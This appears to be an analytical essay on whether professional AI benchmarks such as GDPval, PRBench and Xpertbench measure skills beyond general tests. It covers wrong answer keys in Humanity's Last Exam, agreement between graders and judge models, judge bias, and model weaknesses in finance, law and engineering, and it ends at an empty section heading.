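These results come from ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum of the inputs. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of yes-or-no rules. With those methods, the three factors had a higher squared error than the single index, by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to ridge regression because its predictions were the most accurate. That seems reasonable, since trees need many more than 96 examples to approximate a weighted sum well. But the plan did not specify a method, so the positive result is less secure than the interval suggests.

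The more accurately other benchmarks predict GDPval scores, the less information GDPval adds, so the improvement does not support the case for professional benchmarks. Three factors explained 88% of the variance in GDPval scores, which leaves 12% for noise and anything that only GDPval measures.

However, much of the other benchmarks' predictive power comes from newer and larger models being better. Release date and size alone explained 46% of the variance on the four economic benchmarks, leaving 54% unexplained. The three factors left 19% unexplained, about a third of that 54%. General scores might therefore miss much of the difference in professional performance between models of similar age and size, which matters to an employer choosing among them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for instance, did considerably worse on GDPval than its other scores predicted.

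### Why the two tests can disagree

The structural test can detect only a large separate ability, because a second factor had to account for at least 13% of the variance (1.57/12) to pass. The predictive test can detect much smaller effects, because it compares two predictions for the same models and much of the chance variation cancels out.

A simplified example shows how far apart the tests can be. Suppose that the correlation is 0.8 between any two of the four economic benchmarks, and also between any two of the eight others, but only *c* between an economic benchmark and one of the others. The second eigenvalue is then

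5 − √(2.56 + 32*c*²).

With *c* = 0.7, the two groups differ, but the second eigenvalue is only 0.73, so the structural test misses the difference. The economic benchmarks would pass that test only if *c* fell below about 0.54. The predictive test would detect the difference easily. The average of the other eleven benchmarks would explain 68% of the variance in a hidden economic benchmark, while separate averages for the two groups would explain 75%. That 7-point improvement is about twice the one Zhu found.

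The same example also gives a reason to doubt that the economic benchmarks are special. If they formed a distinct group, separating the groups would improve predictions of the eight other benchmarks by only about 0.02, much less than for the four economic ones. Zhu instead found a larger average improvement on the eight (0.048) than on the four. The leaderboard probably contains more than one dimension, but the extra ones do not seem to separate economic tests from academic ones.

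### Predicting GDPval from other tests

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, compared specific benchmarks with general ones more directly. Their suite, EconEvals, includes a 50-question benchmark for each of 43 occupations in GDPval. They ran ten models on these benchmarks and checked whether a model's score for an occupation predicted its GDPval score for that occupation.

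The average rank correlation was 0.67, which for ten models means that a model's two ranks typically differ by a little over two places. The occupation benchmarks matched or beat general benchmarks as predictors in most cases, and Wan and colleagues report statistical significance for seven out of nine. This favours separate professional tests, but the evidence is weak. With ten models, the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.67 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and averaging over occupations reduces this uncertainty only partly because each occupation uses the same ten models.

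Wan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini rather than professionals to write the questions. The model played a worker with an invented background and asked for help that would save time on a task, and GPT-5.2 checked that each request was realistic and answerable. Wan and colleagues estimate that this cost under $1,000, compared with at least $500,000 for GDPval's tasks. If such questions predict GDPval scores well, that would support testing by occupation but weaken the case for paying experts to write the tests.

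The format could also explain the advantage. EconEvals uses open-ended requests and compares each answer with another model's, so it resembles GDPval more than an exam does. One could test this by using the benchmark for nurses to predict results on lawyers' GDPval tasks. If it predicted them as well as the benchmark for lawyers did, the format would matter more than the occupation. That might happen, because Wan and colleagues found similar rankings across different kinds of work.

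A multiple-choice quiz also ranked models much as GDPval did. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) has 480 questions drawn from the documents of regulators, professional bodies and similar sources. One is about the highest concentration of anaesthetic gas that a vet should allow in the air, which is two parts per million over an hour. When models took the quiz without web access, the correlation between their rankings on it and on GDPval was 0.90 across five models, the same as if two neighbours in the ranking had swapped places. The correlation with GDPval-AA was 0.92 across eleven models.

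This is good evidence for the general-capability view, because recalling an exposure limit has little in common with producing a stage plot. But the models ranged from weak to strong, which makes high correlations more likely. The figures also aren't comparable with the 0.67 from EconEvals, because Krishnan and colleagues used overall GDPval results, which are less noisy than results for one occupation.

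### Benchmarks that are hard to predict

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. When they hid half of a model's scores, they could predict the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not much help in comparing the leading models, which often differ by less. They also caution that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running because it can show where a model fails.

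Some professional benchmarks are much easier than others to predict from scores on other tests, a difference that averages over many benchmarks can hide. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models as agents on 54 benchmarks, each with two different sets of supporting software, and predicted hidden scores from the others. The median error was 6.3 points overall, but 3.5 for LawBench, 12.1 for MedAgentBench and 20.2 for FinanceAgent, the second hardest of the 54 to predict.

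Although FinanceAgent has only 50 tasks, which could make its results noisy, it seems to measure something consistent that the other benchmarks miss. The same systems tend to do best across its tasks, and a single dimension accounts for 69.5% of the variance among the tasks, compared with 49.5% within the average benchmark. FinanceAgent could be measuring skill at financial research, or something narrower, such as how well a model uses the benchmark's tools. Shi and colleagues tested eight models from three companies, which is too few to separate these explanations.

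### Which model leads in which field

If professional skills are partly separate, different models should lead in different fields. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* concludes that they do, based on the scores of 14 models on a 245-task subset. Newer versions of the leading models have since come out, but the scores are still useful for judging how much models specialise.

| Field | Leader | Runner-up | Lead in points |
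|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-5.4, 84.65% | Doubao-2.0-pro, 73.82% | 10.8 |
| Law | Claude Opus 4.6, 65.54% | Doubao-2.0-pro, 65.06% | 0.5 |
| Education | GPT-5.4, 59.29% | GPT-5.2, 58.43% | 0.9 |
| Engineering and applied sciences | Claude Opus 4.6, 49.58% | GPT-5, 48.20% | 1.4 |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude Opus 4.6, 83.02% | GPT-5.4, 80.58% | 2.4 |

ByteDance gives no margins of error, but they can be estimated roughly. Dividing the 245 tasks among five fields gives 49 per field, which is slightly too high because the subset also includes some computer science and healthcare tasks. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points, its average in one field has a standard error of 25/√49, or about 3.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is √2 times that, or about 5 points, so a lead needs to be around 10 points to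 be convincing.

Only GPT-5.4's lead in finance is too large to put down to chance, and only barely. In engineering, Claude Opus 4.6's advantage is only 1.3 standard errors (6.7 points) even over GPT-5.4, which came fifth. The standard error may be slightly overestimated, because the models attempted the same tasks. If they tend to do poorly on the same ones, some of the chance variation cancels out when their scores are compared. With a correlation of 0.5 between their task scores, the standard error of a difference would fall to 3.6 points, which would make the finance lead secure and the 6.7-point gap borderline.

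Comparing the gaps between models across fields is a better test of specialisation. GPT-5.4 is 11.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in finance and 6.7 behind in engineering, a swing of 18.1 points. The standard error of a swing is about 7 points, so this one is 2.5 standard errors from zero. That would be fairly strong evidence if somebody had picked the two models and fields in advance, but it is weaker when the pair is picked because it stands out in a table of 14 models.

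A less prominent pair of models gives stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 10.1 points in law but trailed it by 18.5 in finance. That 28.6-point swing is about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance even after a search for the most striking pair. However, unequal access to search could produce the same pattern without any difference in legal skill, because finance tasks often depend on figures from company reports.

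Most of the results in the table are still consistent with a general factor. The 14 models' rankings in finance and engineering correlate at 0.86. Law is the least typical field, and its rankings correlate at 0.64 to 0.71 with those in the other four. But the law scores span only 18 points, compared with 54 in finance, so random variation could more easily change their order.

ByteDance could settle the engineering question by using all 275 engineering tasks in the full benchmark, because a 6.7-point gap would then be more than three standard errors.

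### What would settle the matter

Researchers could hide all the professional benchmarks at once and predict their scores from general tests alone. Zhu acknowledges that this would be a sharper test than hiding one at a time, which let the other economic benchmarks inform each prediction.

Splitting a legal benchmark at random into two halves is one way to estimate how much of the error in predicting its scores from general tests is noise. If general tests predict models' scores on one half as well as the other half does, the legal benchmark adds nothing to the ranking of models. If the other half predicts those scores much better, the benchmark measures something consistent that general tests miss.

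A model's professional score could differ from what its general scores predict because of a quirk of the format or the grader, so the comparison should use at least two benchmarks per field from different builders. Models that do better at finance on PRBench than their general scores predict should also do better than predicted on Xpertbench's finance tasks. If they don't, the scores reflect the builders' methods more than skill in finance.

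The models should also be close in age. Distinguishing a true correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.9 would take roughly 30 such models, three times as many as Wan and colleagues tested.

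## Whether the experts' answers and the marking can be trusted

Faults in the benchmarks may cause some of the score differences that general tests fail to predict. An answer key can be wrong, and two markers can disagree about whether a memo explains a point well enough. Researchers have measured both kinds of error, so readers can estimate how large a lead must be to be meaningful.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

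In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. About 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading when judged against published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis to reach this figure, and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

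Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the exam, so the audit covers at most about 450 of the 2,500 questions. An answer that conflicts with the literature also isn't necessarily wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* explains that the exam accepted questions based on unpublished research, so a few contributors may have known of results that weren't in the literature. Scale AI, one of the organisers, later did its own check and found an error rate of 18%. Even this lower error rate is much larger than most of the gaps between models' scores that people quote from this exam.

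Zhai, Wang and colleagues (*HLE-Verified*, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent groups of experts then proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and the team certified 1,143 repaired questions and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain.

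The 1,143 include questions where only the worked solution had a fault, which doesn't affect a model's score. "Uncertain" often means the team lacked the expertise to decide. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so doubtful questions in the humanities and engineering mostly ended up in the uncertain group.

Faulty answers were usually wrong rather than incomplete or vague. Wrong answers made up 71% of the answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. In one medical question, a patient had a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem, but the nerve's nuclei are in the midbrain. The faults in the questions varied more by subject. In computer science, 95% were problems of notation or format, and in physics,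 57% were ambiguities or contradictions.

Some of the corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The answer key gave slightly less than always, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed this to always, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had seen a real system reject some drafts could defend the original answer.

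### How the repairs changed the scores

The table gives accuracy in percent on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only those with a repaired question or answer.

| Model | All, original | All, repaired | Faulty, original | Faulty, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
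| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points, and their ranking stayed the same, except that the repairs broke a tie. The gaps between models changed more. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5.1 points to 1.8, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 to 4.9.

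The table also shows roughly how many faults affected the scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the faulty questions but about 10 overall, so those questions must make up about 26% of the total. The figure is nearly the same for most of the other models.

The repaired questions also turned out to be easier than the others. Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of them right but, by the same arithmetic, only about 24% of the rest. Many of the repaired questions may have been ordinary ones that looked hard only because the answer key was wrong. The repairs may also be biased towards the answers that models give, because the team used models' attempts to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although experts made the final choice. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, so the gain of 8 to 12 points may slightly overstate how much the wrong keys had lowered scores.

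Wrong answer keys also limit how high a model can score. If 26% of the questions are faulty and a model matches the key on a fifth of those, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, it will score only about 79% (74 + 5) even if it answers every other question correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which is close to that limit. If Anthropic used the unrepaired questions, the gap between 74.2% and 100% is a poor measure of what the model doesn't know.

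### Why hard questions attract errors

The organisers kept only questions that leading models failed. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps nearly all such questions while removing most sound ones.

Of more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, about 13,000 got past the models. If just 4% of the attempts, or 2,800, had wrong answer keys and all of them got through, they would make up about 22% of the 13,000. The 4% is invented, but the example shows that the exam could end up with many errors even if contributors weren't careless.

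Human review came next and could have caught these errors. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, mainly to help contributors write clear, closed questions. The Decoder reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. A full check would have been expensive because questions that only a handful of specialists can answer need similarly specialized reviewers.

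Selecting tasks for difficulty can also favour tasks with mistaken answers or rubrics. PRBench's "Hard" subset is the half of its tasks on which the tested models scored lowest, and a task with a mistaken rubric is more likely to be in that half. GPQA Diamond has some protection against this problem because it includes only questions that the specialist checkers answered correctly.

HLE-Diamond is a later version of Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers cleaned up the questions with help from research communities. It has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and 272 of the 1,000 include an image. Artificial Analysis warns that HLE-Diamond scores are not directly comparable with its earlier results, which used 2,158 text-only questions from the original exam.

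### When experts disagree about the marks

A professional task has no answer key, so its score depends on the judgement of whoever marks it. GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time about which deliverable was better, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *a* be the share of cases on which two markers agree and *c* the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each mark. Then

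*κ* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose that two lawyers mark the same 100 criteria.

| | Second lawyer: met | Second lawyer: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: met | 50 | 10 |
| First lawyer: not met | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, so *a* is 0.80. Each marks 60% as met, so by chance both would say "met" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and "not met" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, which makes *c* 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58. For GDPval, ignoring ties and assuming each side wins half the time, 71% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.42.

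Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts mark GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 PRBench tasks. The experts' kappa was 0.589, almost the same as in the example, so they probably agreed on about four criteria in five. On a typical rubric of 17 criteria, two experts would disagree on three or four. If one of those is worth ten points, they could score the same memo quite differently.

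Yet experts who reviewed PRBench's rubrics accepted 93.9% of the criteria. The two figures are compatible because reviewing a criterion is very different from marking an answer. A reviewer who knows the law needs only seconds to approve the requirement to cite *Glik v. Cunniffe* in the New Hampshire wiretapping case, but a marker has to read a long answer and decide, for instance, whether a passing mention of *Glik* among four other cases counts. The 93.9% is also not corrected for chance, so a reviewer who approved 94% of the criteria without reading them would have produced much the same figure.

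Markers disagree less on some professional tasks. In *ProfBench*, a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, two further specialists re-marked 1,127 combinations of an answer and a criterion. Agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two markers. The criteria may explain some of the difference. Many only require the answer to state a particular fact, such as that a breach of a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Reviewers had also flagged 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. But criteria precise enough for anyone to mark may miss what a good professional would value, such as a coherent argument.

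Experts can also disagree legitimately. Two experienced editors may prefer different articles without either being wrong, and forcing them to agree would make the benchmark more consistent but less representative of the profession.

### How well judge models agree with experts

Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the judge model for PRBench because it agreed with their experts about as well as GPT-4.1 did and was cheaper. Its average kappa with the experts was 0.603, compared with 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for the third candidate, Claude Haiku 4.5.

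On these figures, o4-mini agrees with an expert as well as another expert does, but this is partly because the experts disagree so much with each other, so it doesn't show that the judge is as good as an expert. ProfBench's experts were far more consistent, and its judge models fell well short of them. Its best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro F1 of 0.792, which is the average of the F1 scores for criteria that are met and criteria that are not. In PRBench's results, a judge with a macro F1 of about 0.80 has a kappa of about 0.60, so ProfBench's judges probably have a kappa near 0.6 as well, compared with 0.912 for its experts.

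| Benchmark | What the markers decide | Experts with experts | Judge model with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | which deliverable is better | 71% | 66% |
| PRBench | whether a criterion is met | kappa 0.589 | kappa 0.603 (o4-mini) |
| ProfBench | whether a criterion is met | kappa 0.912 | macro F1 0.792 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval has an agreement rate of 66%, five points below the rate for human graders. Random guessing would give 50%, so the automated grader's margin above chance is about a quarter smaller than the human graders'.

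ByteDance calibrated the judge for *Xpertbench* with examples that experts had marked. The company reports that agreement minus disagreement was 52 percentage points. That means 76% agreement and 24% disagreement if there were no ties, or 71% and 19% if a tenth of the cases were ties. The result looks better than GDPval's, but the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Whether judges favour their own family

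Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes help one model more than another. Akyürek and colleagues pooled the marks for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their kappa of 0.603 doesn't rule out a bias toward either. Such a bias would matter because the judge, o4-mini, comes from OpenAI, whose GPT-5 models ranked first on PRBench's hard tasks.

*ProfBench* measured such preferences. Experts marked answers from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1. For each model, *ProfBench* subtracted the share of criteria that the experts marked as met from the share that the judge marked as met. The bias index is the largest of these three differences minus the smallest. A judge that overrates every model by the same amount gets zero, because the gaps between models stay the same.

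| Judge | Bias for o3 | Bias for DeepSeek R1 | Bias for Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −0.5 | −5.6 | −5.0 | 5.1 |
| o3, high reasoning | +2.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −11.6 | −9.3 | −8.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed reasoning | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

As a grader, GPT-4.1 is too generous by about five points, but almost equally so to o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gives o3, also an OpenAI model, an advantage of about five points over the other two. The evidence that graders favour models from their own family is otherwise mixed. Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 each graded the other more leniently than itself, though DeepSeek R1 only slightly.

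The smaller bias estimates may be noise. The test used about 1,220 criteria per model. If a judge errs on a fifth of them, the standard error is about 1.3 points for one model's bias and about 1.8 points for the difference between two models. GPT-5's bias of 5.1 points is therefore fairly convincing, but a bias of 1.5 points is not.

To limit the bias, the NVIDIA team chose a judge with a low index instead of adjusting the scores afterwards. It settled on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with high reasoning effort for physics, chemistry and style and low effort for everything else. This judge came within half a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro F1 and cost $0.70 per run instead of $41.46. But the team picked it from dozens of options using the same data that produced its index of 0.5, so the index is probably low partly by luck.

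Artificial Analysis instead uses panels like GDPval-AA's, with one judge each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, the same judge marks a given rubric check for every model. A panel dilutes any favouritism judges show towards their own company's models, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage to companies without a judge. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the next two models on GDPval-AA by about ten Elo points, which is an advantage of only 1.4 percentage points in a direct comparison. If the Anthropic judge decided a third of the comparisons and favoured Claude by about four percentage points in those, that would account for the whole lead.

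### Criteria that a model wrote

A judge can mark perfectly and still give the wrong result if the criteria favour one model. *ProfBench* cites DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, as an example. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the criteria and the reference answers, and no expert checked the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored above 48.5 out of 50 on all four of the benchmark's measures, by far the best result. Its lead may partly reflect merit, but it scored below GPT-5 and o3 on ProfBench, where people wrote all the criteria without help from models.

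Gemini 2.5 Pro helped draft the rubrics for *Xpertbench* but came last on the benchmark. Experts edited the drafts and wrote the reference answers, which may be the more important protection. In *FinProBench*, the 2026 benchmark of financial documents, criteria for specialised occupations were much more complete when they came from professionals' documents than when a model had only the task description. Experts wrote neither list by hand, so the comparison shows the value of professional source material more than the value of expert authors.

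### How large a lead has to be

Random marking errors shrink the gaps between models. Suppose that a judge gets 20% of its verdicts wrong, whether or not the criterion is met. A model that truly meets a share *p* of the criteria will then get an average score of

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

Two models with true scores of 50% and 60% would get 50% and 56%. The better model still comes first, but its lead is smaller, so a benchmark needs more tasks to distinguish that lead from chance.

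ProfBench's chosen judge put the overall scores of the three test models within 0.7 to 1.3 points of the experts' marks. It got many individual criteria wrong, but those it wrongly marked as met mostly offset those it wrongly marked as unmet. An overall score can therefore be quite reliable even when the judge's verdict on a single answer is not.

Adding more tasks doesn't reduce errors that consistently favour one model. For rubric benchmarks, ProfBench suggests that a carefully chosen judge may shift the gap between two companies' models by a point or two, and a poor one by five. Judge bias could therefore easily account for the 0.5-point lead in law on *Xpertbench*, but GPT-5.4's 10.8-point lead in finance is larger than any bias that a reasonable judge showed. Repairing Humanity's Last Exam changed the gap between two models by as much as 3.7 points, so a lead of less than about four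 points on the unrepaired version is weak evidence that one model is better.

The bias figures come from answers that three models wrote in mid-2025. Today's models write differently, so a judge that was fair to o3 may be biased for or against GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers could check by having experts mark a sample of each new model's answers. Measuring the gap in bias between two models to within about two points either way would require roughly 4,000 criteria per model, or about 235 rubrics of PRBench's typical length.

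## Where models fall short in finance, law, engineering and the humanities

Grading errors explain part of the gap between current scores and 100%. If a judge gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong, the top score of 61% on Scale AI's leaderboard for PRBench's legal tasks in early December 2026 corresponds to a true score of about 69%. The top model would still miss nearly a third of the points, and the reasons are easier to see in the criteria that models fail than in the total score.

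### Finance

PRBench's treasurer has to keep a bank's liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum after a fall in government bond prices. The ratio is

liquid assets / net cash outflows over 30 days of stress,

and regulators normally require at least 100%. Suppose that the shock leaves the bank with $98 billion of liquid assets against $100 billion of outflows, a ratio of 98%. Postponing $5 billion of payments beyond the 30 days raises it to 98/95, or 103%. A six-month loan of $5 billion, secured on assets that don't count as liquid, has the same effect by raising the top of the fraction to 103. Borrowing against government bonds that already count does nothing, because a bond stops counting once the bank has pledged it.

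A good answer therefore lists the steps the treasurer should take, in order, and shows whether each one changes the numerator or the denominator. The rubric that Akyürek and colleagues published for this task also requires at least three numerical warning signs, the closing times of payment systems, five assumptions and a team responsible for each step. Stating the formula correctly is the only criterion under "financial accuracy" and earns 10 of the 124 points, while practical guidance earns 75. An exam question about the formula would test almost nothing else the treasurer needs.

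In the tests of late 2025, models did relatively well at following instructions and giving practical guidance. They did worse on accuracy, field-specific diligence, and "process transparency and auditability", the rubric category for showing the formulas, steps and data so that another professional can check the work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best at following instructions but outside the top four overall, so a model can do what the client asked and still give weak financial advice. Comparisons between categories are rough because the criteria in one may be harder to meet than those in another.

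Some weaknesses were much narrower. Akyürek and colleagues grouped similar criteria automatically and found that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34 on international corporate tax, where the best model scored 0.76. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the team chose it from many groups for its size.

The best finance score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 59.5% in late 2026, set by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on Scale AI's leaderboard. Scale AI still lists transparency and handling uncertainty as consistent weaknesses, but that list accompanies results from 2025, so newer models may have different weaknesses.

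FinProBench, from August 2026, compares agents' work with documents that financial professionals published. The human documents scored about three points higher overall, which was within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues found that the human documents were best on complete structure, accurate data, compliance and presentation, while Alibaba's agent Qoder was best on depth of analysis and disclosure of risk. Analysis, which people often assume to be the hardest part for a machine, was therefore not the agents' weak point. The professionals probably had help, since a published fund report has usually passed through a compliance department.

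| Source of the document | Average score | 95% interval | Tasks won, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 73.7 | 68.5 to 78.9 | 8 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 70.3 | 64.4 to 76.2 | 3 |
| Qoder (Alibaba) | 70.2 | 65.6 to 74.7 | 2 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 69.6 | 62.7 to 76.6 | 7 |

Claude Code had the lowest average but won more than twice as many tasks as either of the other agents. Judging by its interval, its scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with about 10 for Qoder. An employer would have to check such an agent's work more closely, because one excellent report is weak evidence that the next will be good.

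Agents also struggle with questions that have fairly short answers but need research first. One question in *Finance Reasoning*, which Snorkel AI built with finance experts, is how heavy the interest burden of AT&T's postretirement benefits was in 2024, and what this indicates about how the company manages its long-term debts. The agent has to find the interest cost in the accounts, choose a sensible comparison, and interpret the result. Snorkel AI has since archived the benchmark. In its last results table, Grok 4 led with 53.1%, just ahead of GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, with 52%. The best score on DAYJOB: Tax, a newer test of tax work from Finley and colleagues, is similar at 50.6%.

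### Law

In PRBench's New Hampshire case, a client recorded a police officer without asking, and state law requires everyone in a conversation to consent to a recording. A model that applies only this rule will wrongly conclude that the client is probably guilty.

A good defence lawyer would then point out that the statute covers speech only if the speaker reasonably believes nobody will intercept it, and that an officer on duty in somebody's driveway can hardly believe that. The lawyer would add that the First Amendment protects filming police in public, and that New Hampshire's highest court requires a knowing intent to break the wiretapping law. If the indictment doesn't allege that intent, the lawyer can ask the court to dismiss it. The rubric gives seven points for the consent rule and seven for its limit, but most of the other points are for applying the law to the driveway, the officer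 and the indictment.

Under the rubric, an answer earns credit for noticing that New Hampshire's statute differs from the one in neighbouring Massachusetts, and for relying on a decision that binds federal courts in the region. The lawyer also asked how to defeat the charge before trial, so even a strong argument for the jury would not answer the question.

Akyürek and colleagues score "procedural correctness" separately from "legal accuracy". In late 2025, GPT-5 led on accuracy and beat Grok 4 Fast Reasoning by more than 10% on procedure. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning led by a wide margin on "risk and ethical disclosure", which covers disclaimers and the limits of the advice. That lead offers clients little reassurance, since a model can attach a good disclaimer to bad advice. Models also varied widely in their knowledge of specialised law. On criteria about international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64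 and Grok 4 scored 0.16.

The newest legal scores are harder to explain. In early December 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 led with 61.2%, followed by Muse Spark Open with 59.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 58.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1%, almost six points below GPT-5, even though it is more than a year newer and ran at a higher reasoning setting. The margins of error are under one point, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

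GPT-6.2 Astra may have scored lower than GPT-5 on PRBench because it writes shorter answers and so mentions fewer of the points on each rubric, or because the judge, o4-mini, marks its style more harshly. Weaker legal knowledge is a very unlikely cause. Lawyers could test these explanations by marking a sample of both models' answers. They might find that GPT-6.2 Astra omits points, a fault that PRBench would have caught and no bar exam would reveal, or that the benchmark's judge is at fault.

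Other legal benchmarks test parts of legal work that PRBench mostly leaves out. *PLawBench* (2026) follows a matter from the first consultation, where the model must identify the legal issues and clarify the facts, through case analysis to a formal document. Its comparison of benchmarks lists PRBench as lacking standard legal documents. For *LexRubric* (2026), legal practitioners and people with doctorates wrote common standards for eight recurring requirements, including emergency procedure, seeking missing information and adapting advice to another jurisdiction. Three experts worked on each item in turn, for between $44.10 and $73.50 apiece.

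*JudgmentBench* (2026) has tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work at a large firm. In one, the model reads a side letter, a private agreement that supplements a main contract, and looks for most-favoured-nation clauses, which entitle one party to any better terms that another party gets. It must also make a table of what might trigger them. A model could correctly define a side letter and a most-favoured-nation clause and still overlook the clause that costs the client money. Another task asks for an email telling a client what a company may not do between signing a deal and closing it, and has 26 criteria for grading the email.

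### Engineering

The gap between answering questions and producing finished work is probably widest in engineering. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (March 2026), which has over 57,000 items in nine engineering fields, reported near-expert performance from the leading models. GPT-5 lost only 1.4%, while small models with seven or eight billion parameters did much worse. This suggests that a lack of engineering knowledge no longer limits the best models much.

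Engineers apply that knowledge to drawings, and a mistake in reading one carries through the whole design. For a beam resting on supports at both ends under an even load *w* per metre, the greatest bending moment is

*wL*²/8,

where *L* is the span, and the sag grows with *L*⁴. Suppose that the drawing shows a span of 6.6 metres and the model reads 6.0. The real beam will have to withstand 21% more bending than the model designed for, and it will sag 46% more. Every formula in the calculation may be correct. A question that simply states the span cannot detect this mistake.

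*CivilCADBench* (November 2026) tests whether models can understand, reconstruct and design sets of civil engineering drawings. It also describes several related tests, including one in which a model reads fifteen measurements from three views of a prefabricated bridge pier. In another, DrawingVQA, practitioners helped write questions about construction drawings, and models did far worse than professionals. These questions have definite answers, so the gap suggests that models have difficulty even reading the plans, before they design anything.

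*PLE* (2026), short for "Physical-Engineering's Last Exam", requires an agent to produce the design itself. Its 85 tasks, published in October, cover electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. The agent must work from project files in different formats, model the physics, follow building codes and keep down the cost of materials and installation. It must then produce two- and three-dimensional drawings that a licensed reviewer would be willing to sign. These requirements can conflict. For example, a thicker beam may satisfy the code but exceed the budget or leave too little room for a duct.

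Practising engineers wrote some of PLE's tasks entirely themselves. For others, they supplied only the problem, and a team of AI agents built the project files, the grader and the reference design. Engineers then checked these tasks and made them harder. Tasks that models helped to write carry the same risk of gaps as model-drafted rubrics, so the tasks written entirely by engineers are more reliable evidence.

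*Buildrix* (2026) compares an agent's result, time and cost with those of building engineers on projects the engineers have already completed. This is a better comparison than a percentage alone, but the benchmark had only eight pilot projects in June. On the broader *Xpertbench*, the best engineering score was just under 50% in April 2026, though the engineering category also includes laboratory science. There is therefore good evidence that models fall short at reading drawings, but less evidence that they fall short at producing complete designs.

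### The humanities

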